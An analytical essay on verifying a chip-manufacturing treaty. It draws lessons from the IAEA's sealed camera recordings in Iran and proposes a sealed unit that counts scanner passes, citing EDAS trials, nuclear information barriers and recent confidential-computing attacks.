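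A rival who copied an encrypted log in 2027 could read it in 2040 if someone had broken the cipher by then, even if the foundry had since switched to a better one. The foundry can avoid this risk by applying secret sharing to the log itself instead of the key. Each holder then stores a string of numbers as long as the log, and no amount of computing power can extract anything from one string alone. If each entry took up a kilobyte, a month's 2.2 million entries would need 2.2 gigabytes per holder. The foundry would have to deliver the strings by courier or over links that future computers couldn't break. Destroying one holder's string wouldn't destroy the record, but three holders could still conspire to read it.

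### What Iran agreed to in February 2021

The 2015 deal let the IAEA monitor Iran more extensively than ordinary safeguards allow. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law to press Washington to lift its sanctions, and on 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that the extra monitoring would end on 23 February. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, went to Tehran, and on 21 February he and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, announced an understanding that let the agency continue its "necessary verification and monitoring activities" for up to three months. The text is in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), dated 23 February. The agency's later reports have the same title, so they appear below by date.

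The details were in an annex that neither side published. Iran's atomic energy organisation said that it would keep recording, hand over the data if Washington lifted its sanctions, and erase the data if the sanctions were not fully gone within three months, according to Davenport. In its report of 14 April 2022, the IAEA instead wrote that it understood it would receive the data if Iran resumed its commitments under the 2015 deal. In practice, both conditions required Iran and the United States to revive the deal, and an Iranian envoy later told reporters that the IAEA would get no camera data unless the deal was fully restored (Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*).

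The equipment included an enrichment monitor at Natanz, a flow meter at a heavy-water plant, and cameras at the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under ordinary safeguards. The recordings mattered because they would show how many centrifuges Iran had built, and therefore whether it could have equipped a secret plant. A scanner log would serve a similar purpose in a chip treaty.

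The agency put its seals on the storage media, which stayed in Iran, and the two sides used no cryptographic sharing of the data. Grossi said in May that the information remained "under the custody of the Agency" at each site (World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June* (2021)). But a seal only shows whether someone has opened a container. It can't stop the owner of the building from keeping inspectors out or removing the container.

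### The extension and the missing storage unit

On 24 May 2021 Grossi and Salehi agreed that the equipment would keep recording and the data would stay in storage until 24 June, according to that day's IAEA report. Four days later Iran wrote that it had not extended the understanding and had only decided not to erase the data for up to a month. On 17 June Grossi asked what would happen after the 24th. Iran had not answered by the IAEA report of 25 June 2021, and the agency had received only informal indications that its cameras were still running.

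On 23 June, the day before the extension ran out, an apparent sabotage attack hit a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September. According to the IAEA report of 7 September 2021, two cameras looked intact, one was severely damaged, and one was in pieces. The inspectors recovered storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without reading the contents. The storage medium and recording unit of the fourth were missing.

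Masterson (2022) reports in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* that Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted sabotage had destroyed the records. Grossi doubted that the unit had simply vanished and called its disappearance "very strange". Iran also suggested that a foreign power might have hacked the cameras to carry out the attack, which Grossi called absurd. According to the IAEA report of 15 December 2021, the agency agreed that month to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera. A foundry that suffered a sabotage attack could likewise claim that a verifier's instruments had been hacked to carry it out.

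Iran also had leverage over the other cameras, because equipment that doesn't regularly transmit data to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months, and that period ended around 24 August. On 12 September, Grossi and Salehi's successor, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under both sides' seals (IAEA report of 12 September 2021). Inspectors did this between 20 and 22 September everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September (IAEA report of 26 September 2021). Iran argued that the agreement did not cover Karaj.

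The workshop got new cameras only in December. Masterson cites a Wall Street Journal report that it had restarted in August and that Iran had since made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. The agency never established what the workshop produced during the gap.

### Cameras removed, recordings unread

On 8 June 2022, as the IAEA's board moved to censure Iran, Iran asked the agency to remove monitoring equipment that ordinary safeguards did not require. Between 9 and 11 June, inspectors removed 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter, and stored them at the same sites under IAEA seals. About 40 cameras required under ordinary safeguards stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Grossi said in the IAEA report of 9 June 2022 that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall everything within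 three to four weeks.

Iran did not allow this. When the IAEA reported on 7 September 2022, more than 12 weeks had passed, and the recordings from 21 February 2021 to 8 June 2022 were still in Iran under the agency's seal. If the agency ever received them, it would have to establish whether they were complete and accurate. Even then, it expected considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

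In May 2023 Iran let the IAEA put cameras back in workshops at Esfahan, but the agency concluded in its report of 31 May 2023 that it could no longer re-establish "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record it needs to account for everything a state has made. It would have to start from a new baseline, and it couldn't rule out that Iran had made many more centrifuges than inspectors had seen. Later that year, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the agency still had no access to any camera data recorded since February 2021. Eslami told Grossi that September to expect no progress until other countries lifted their sanctions (Arms Control Today's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*). In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) wrote that it would not be able to restore its lost knowledge of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

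The recordings may no longer exist. Inspectors had stored some of them at Esfahan, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and no public account appears to say whether they survived. A year later the agency had still not returned to the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By then it had also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, because of the war and the loss of access afterwards rather than the arrangement over the recordings.

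### Whether the arrangement was worth making

Grossi never presented the arrangement as a lasting solution. After the September 2021 agreement, he said it was meant to "allow time for diplomacy" (Davenport 2021, *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*). Without that agreement, the IAEA's board would almost certainly have censured Iran, and European governments feared censure would harm the negotiations to restore the 2015 deal. The alternative in February 2021 was probably no recording at all, because Iranian law required the extra monitoring to stop. Instead, most of the cameras kept running for over 15 months. If the negotiators had succeeded in that time, the agency would have recovered much of the record, apart from the gap at Karaj.

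This defence has some force, but the arrangement also gave Iran a bargaining tool, since it could apply pressure at each expiry date and service visit. In September 2021 the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* suggested that Iran's new president might see the ambiguity as leverage. It also warned that losing the record could prevent a deal, since the United States would keep negotiating only while it believed the deal's benefits could be recovered. The arrangement gave negotiators more time, but when the talks failed the agency had gained nothing from it.

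Iran could keep the recordings by holding on to the boxes and waiting, without breaking a seal or a cipher. A foundry that held the only encrypted copy of its log could do the same, even if five governments held valid shares of the key. Verifiers would therefore need enough key shares outside the host state's control, and either an encrypted copy of the log outside the country or the log itself split among holders.

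In other respects a scanner log is easier to protect than camera footage. A foundry can send out its root and shares every night, so the verifier would notice the next morning if they stopped, whereas the IAEA spent the summer of 2021 unsure whether its cameras were working. The treaty could also count missing records as full use. If a fire destroyed a month of one EUV scanner's records, the verifier could assume that the scanner had run at its full capacity of 108,000 passes, instead of the 60,000 that is normal at the illustrative site. An honest foundry would lose 48,000 passes of its allowance, or 2,400 wafers, and a dishonest one would gain nothing from the fire.

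The trigger for unsealing also needs to be independent of other disputes. If the United States restricts the servicing of China's scanners, China might offer to unseal its logs only once the restrictions end. The verifier would then have to wait for a trade dispute to be settled, as the IAEA had to wait for sanctions relief.

A government may still refuse to let any copy leave the country. In that case, sealed logs at the fab could be a reasonable stopgap while negotiators finish a treaty, if the negotiators set a deadline for opening the logs or sending a copy abroad. The IAEA's arrangement with Iran set only a date after which Iran could erase the data.

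## Computing the totals inside the fab

Iran could withhold the IAEA's recordings because they were stored in its own buildings. A chip treaty could avoid that problem by requiring only the necessary totals, computed as the scanners produce their data. A sealed unit in the fab would copy each scanner's messages, add up passes and hours, discard the rest and issue a signed total. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the totals were added correctly without trusted hardware, but they start from a log that the foundry supplies, whereas the unit would read the messages before the foundry could edit them.

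The design below is inferred, and its production figures are illustrative. Researchers have built and tested several of its parts for nuclear inspection.

### From the scanner's cable to a signed total

A scanner reports to the fab's control computer over a network cable. Most chipmaking machines use a common message format, SECS/GEM, and can send a message whenever a wafer starts or finishes. The same cable may carry process settings and measurements. The unit would handle this traffic in five stages:

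1. A splitter copies everything on the cable, and a one-way link carries the copy into the unit.
2. A filter picks out the messages that mark the start or end of a pass. It keeps the scanner's number, the type of event and the time, and erases everything else from memory at once.
3. A counter adds each pass, and the time it took, to the running totals W and H for that type of scanner. It also notes any gap in the traffic.
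4. At the end of the month, once the foundry has filed its declaration, the unit either releases its totals or compares them with the cap.
5. An output gate signs one message of fixed length and shows it to the foundry, which forwards it to the verifier.

The order of steps in the fourth stage matters. In their slides *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, Tolk and Zendel (2009) discuss instruments that the IAEA shares with plant operators. They advise against sharing data with an operator before it has made its declaration, because the operator could adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors.

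The foundry would mainly fear that the verifier had rigged the unit to leak scanner settings. If the unit outputs only one yes or no a month, it can leak at most 12 bits a year, and specifying a single dose between 20 and 80 millijoules per square centimetre, to the nearest hundredth, takes 13. If it reports six totals a month, a rigged unit could alter the last two digits of each to send about 40 bits a month, enough for three doses. The foundry can prevent this by adding up its own log and refusing to forward any message that doesn't match. Any random number in the signature could also hide data.

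Each side would need to check different things:

| Part | What the foundry must be able to check | What the verifier must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Splitter and one-way link | Nothing can travel back to the scanner, and a power failure leaves the cable working | The link copies all the traffic, and nothing sits between it and the scanner |
| Filter | It keeps only the agreed fields | It recognises every message that marks a pass |
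| Counter | The totals match the foundry's own log | Nobody can reset or change the totals |
| Output gate | The message has a fixed format and leaves at a fixed time | The signing key exists only inside the unit |
| Case | It contains no radio or hidden storage | Opening it destroys the key |

Both sides would also need the circuit drawings and the source code, and each should compile the code itself to confirm that it produces the software in the unit. Once the unit has handled real data, the foundry won't want inspectors to take it away, and the verifier won't want the foundry to open it. To avoid this, the two sides could build, say, ten identical units, each take apart a few chosen at random, and install one of the others. The units that leave the site would then never have handled process data. When the installed unit wears out, the two sides can destroy it together at the fab.

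### The signal tap that Sandia and Euratom tested

The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) resembles the first stage of this design. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed it with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors normally install their own instruments in nuclear plants because they can't be sure the operator's data are genuine, but there isn't always room or money for two sets. *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication* (Ross, Baldwin et al., 2010) proposed giving inspectors a signed copy of the operator's signal instead, taken as close to the sensor as possible because data are easy to manipulate once they travel along a cable.

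Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues set out what each side required in *Enhanced Data Authentication System* (2013). Inspectors wanted a copy of the data that matched the original bit for bit, included everything sent in both directions, could be shown to come from the agreed point on the cable, and stayed secret from third parties. They also had to be able to interpret it. Seeing the messages "on" and "off" is useless if the operator has secretly swapped their meanings. A foundry could use the same trick by relabelling "wafer finished" as a routine status message.

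Above all, operators wanted the tap never to interfere with their equipment. It had to pass on all data unaltered and without delay, even if it lost power, and prevent inspectors from sending signals back through it. It also had to comply with any technical standards that applied to the instrument. Operators wanted to be able to unplug it at any time and reconnect the original cable.

*Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes the resulting device, a plastic box of 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres. The operator's wires run straight through the box, so they keep working when the box has no power. A circuit senses the signal on the wires and passes it across an isolating barrier that data can cross only towards the inspector. A computer the size of a credit card then groups the data into packets, timestamps,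 signs and encrypts each one, and sends it to the inspector's computer. It also sends a regular "heartbeat" message to confirm that it is working.

Euratom and Sandia tried two of these boxes at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in north-west England from March to November 2015. They connected the boxes to a barcode reader and a weighing scale at the portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues (2017), in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, report that the boxes copied 698 barcode readings and 663 weighings, all of which matched the operator's records. Inspectors could combine the two streams to follow activity at the portal in more detail than either stream allowed. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not disturbed the plant.

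The trial recorded only about five events a day, while the illustrative site makes more than 70,000 passes a day. The trial had no errors in 1,361 events, but that is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.2 per cent. At that rate the unit would miss some 1,300 of the site's 600,000 monthly EUV passes, equivalent to 66 wafers. The bigger gap in the evidence is that the reported results cover copying and interference but not how well the box resisted an operator trying to deceive it, which a treaty would also depend on.

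The trial exposed several such weaknesses. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, report that the box lost track of the time when its power failed. It couldn't tell if someone had disconnected the operator's cable or was sending data on wires that should have been unused, and its case didn't protect the cryptographic keys. Their next version detected all this interference and kept time to within about 13 seconds a month. If someone tampered with it, it would destroy its key in about 50 microseconds. The parts cost roughly $370 per box in a batch of ten.

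EDAS doesn't seem to have gone into routine use. A commercial vendor was evaluating it in December 2016. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, a Sandia review by Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), describes it only as field tested. Its inventors received a US patent in 2020 (Thomas, Hymel and Baldwin, *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods*). The developers meant EDAS to complement inspectors' own instruments (Thomas 2016, *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*).

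For a foundry, the main drawback of EDAS is that it gives inspectors all the data that passes through it. The box doesn't interpret the data, which keeps it simple, and the inspector's computer does so later. The confidentiality requirement protects the data from eavesdroppers, but nothing on either list hides anything from the inspector. On a scanner cable, a full copy could include dose, focus, alignment corrections and reticle names. Finch and colleagues noted that operators' data may be proprietary, and they looked for uses where this would matter less. They chose plants that pack spent nuclear fuel for burial, where the data are mostly weights and movements.

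A fab version would therefore have to interpret the messages inside the box and discard most of them. That makes the software longer and harder to check. If the filter misreads a message, the verifier also can't go back to the original data unless the foundry has kept a sealed copy.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Researchers working on how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads have studied this kind of filter for decades. Inspectors want to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead, but a full measurement of its radiation could reveal how it is built. An information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with a threshold agreed in advance, and shows only whether the object passed.

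The United Kingdom and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies depend on its mix of isotopes, and weapons-grade plutonium has a high ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Their device measured this ratio and reported only whether it was above a set threshold. It ran on batteries and used standard electronic parts. Engineers wrote its software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code close to the processor's own instructions, to see which version a suspicious partner could check more easily.

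Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports on the tests. In 2012 the team measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. In 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognised reference samples and estimated how often it would wrongly pass or fail an object in a laboratory. It could confirm weapons-grade plutonium under laboratory conditions. The two governments stressed that it was a research tool and that using it on unknown objects in the field would be much harder.

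Because the team published its method in detail, others could look for faults. Four researchers in Norway re-analysed data from the project and found discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) then examined whether other radioactive sources could spoof the device, in *Investigating the method of UK – Norway initiative Information Barrier*. A verifier for scanners should probably insist on the same openness. Publishing the filter's code would reveal no process settings, since the settings are in the data.

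Counting passes is much easier than identifying plutonium because a scanner's messages are exact, with no spectrum to fit or background to subtract. But an information barrier examines an object for a short time while both sides watch, whereas a unit in a fab would run unattended for years in a building that one side controls.

The British–Norwegian project also shows how much inspectors need to know about a site before they can trust a sealed box. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegians played inspectors visiting a fictional country's weapons laboratory. Their hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors couldn't rule out that the hosts might spoof the radiation detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. In a fab, inspectors would similarly need to know how each scanner is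 wired to its splitter. A foundry could put a small computer between the two that deletes the record of every tenth wafer, and the sealed box would sign the wrong total even if it worked correctly.

### Limited access to enrichment halls

Inspectors would therefore have to see the scanners and their cables occasionally. The rules for uranium enrichment plants show how a secretive industry can accept such visits. These plants use thousands of centrifuges, linked by pipes into groups called cascades. The centrifuge designs are commercially valuable, and governments also guard them because they could help others make bomb material. But inspectors still need to know that a plant declared for reactor fuel isn't making highly enriched uranium.

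In November 1980 six holders of centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to find a solution. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that after two and a half years they chose an approach they called limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade halls. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the halls and enter them only occasionally, without advance notice. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* records the project's conclusion of 4 February 1983 that this would meet the IAEA's objectives while minimising the risk of revealing sensitive information. The project also wanted the rules to apply equally to every technology holder. Foundries would surely ask for the same, since none would want to admit inspectors while a competitor kept them out.

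Inspectors at a typical plant may enter the cascade halls four to twelve times a year, and the operator has up to two hours to let them in. The operator can cover equipment in that time, as a host can under managed access at a chemical plant, but has far too little time to rearrange a cascade's pipes.

Two hours would also be too short to hide an undeclared scanner, since a modern one is as big as a bus and takes months to install. Inspectors could count the machines, compare them with the register, follow each cable from scanner to splitter, and check the seals. The foundry could meanwhile switch off the screens and hide the lot labels. But an engineer could unplug a small computer from a cable within minutes, so the unit would need to detect any break in the cable, as the later version of EDAS could, and inspectors would need to ask for an explanation of each break.

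### Confidential-computing processors as the sealed unit

The two sides could run the filter on a commercial processor with confidential-computing features instead of building a special device. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips that encrypt a program's data while it runs, so that the owner of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read or alter it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The verifier could check the attestation from abroad to confirm that the agreed filter was adding up the passes. Companies already use these features to process sensitive data on rented machines.

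The protection is weakest against the building's owner, the person a treaty has most reason to worry about. Intel and AMD don't promise that it will withstand someone who can physically tamper with the computer. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks of this kind, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between the processor and its memory, built from parts costing about $50 to $1,000. Some recovered the secret keys behind attestation, which a foundry could use to pass off altered software as genuine and report any total it liked.

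Other attacks need no hardware. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center described a flaw in AMD processors that let someone in control of a machine interfere with a protected program running on it. AMD had issued a fix, but in a fab the person responsible for installing it might be the one cheating.

A tamper-detecting case around the computer would make physical attacks much harder, but not impossible for a government. Tolk and Zendel advise IAEA equipment designers to assume that an opponent knows everything about the system except its keys and passwords, can get a copy to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of its case.

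Anyone who controls the manufacturer's master keys could forge attestations, and all three companies are American. China would have good reason to reject their chips, and the United States would have good reason to reject a Chinese equivalent. TSMC also makes AMD's and Nvidia's processors, so a TSMC fab might be monitored by a chip that TSMC made.

A unit that counts wafers doesn't need such a powerful processor. The illustrative site's 2.2 million passes a month average less than one a second, so a cheap, slow chip could keep up even with dozens of messages per pass. An older, simpler chip is easier to inspect under a microscope, and each side could supply its own. The unit would then contain two processors that read the same traffic and release a total only if they agree, as the sealed computers would in Cankaya's plan for AI data centres. Confidential computing could add protection inside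 the case, but it would be a poor choice as the only safeguard.

### What the foundry would object to

**Contamination** is the easiest objection to meet. Dust ruins chips, so foundries limit what enters the cleanroom. An optical splitter for a fibre cable has no fan and needs no power, and the rest of the unit can sit on the service floor below or in a server room. But moving the unit away from the scanner leaves more cable exposed, which Ross and colleagues wanted to avoid. They suggested running the cable through a conduit that reveals tampering. A better long-term solution would be for ASML's software to sign each message inside the scanner, though the verifier would then have to trust that software and anyone able to change it.

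**Downtime** worries foundries because a stopped scanner is expensive. If one of the illustrative site's EUV scanners stops for an hour, it loses 83 passes at its average pace, or about four wafers' worth. At $18,000 a wafer, that is $75,000 if the scanner can't catch up later. A fail-safe tap like the one in EDAS should not stop a scanner even if the unit breaks down, and engineers could install it during scheduled maintenance. But repairs would be slower than a foundry is used to. The IAEA keeps shared equipment under seal, and Tolk and Zendel warn that the operator can't open it without the agency present, even when it has failed. The foundry would at least need the right to bypass the tap, and the verifier would want an automatic record of each bypass.

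**Liability for lost wafers** could be harder to settle. Ross and colleagues noted that inspectorates couldn't accept liability for a malfunction, and the OPCW's rules exempt it from liability for leaks. A foundry that lost a lot of 25 nearly finished wafers would want about $450,000 in compensation, at the same price. It might also blame the unit for losses that had another cause. Running the unit on a few scanners for several months before the treaty takes effect would give both sides a record of normal losses. Member governments could then pay into a compensation fund, and independent engineers could decide claims. The fund would need a limit, but even ten such lots a year would cost only $4.5 million.

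**Software updates** should need signatures from both sides before the unit accepts them. Under the IAEA's arrangements for shared equipment, the agency must approve and install every upgrade and patch. A foundry would not accept that for a unit that reads its scanner traffic, because a new version could loosen the filter without its knowledge. Requiring both signatures would give each side a veto, including over urgent security fixes.

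Scanner updates would cause more frequent trouble. When ASML changes the software, the messages may change too, and the filter might stop recognising some passes, so ASML would have to give both sides the new message definitions in advance. The unit could also report how many messages it had failed to recognise, without revealing their contents. If the foundry refused to approve a correction, the full-capacity rule for missing records could apply to that scanner in the meantime. The rule shouldn't apply if the verifier refused, because a hostile government could then use up a foundry's allowance by declining to sign.
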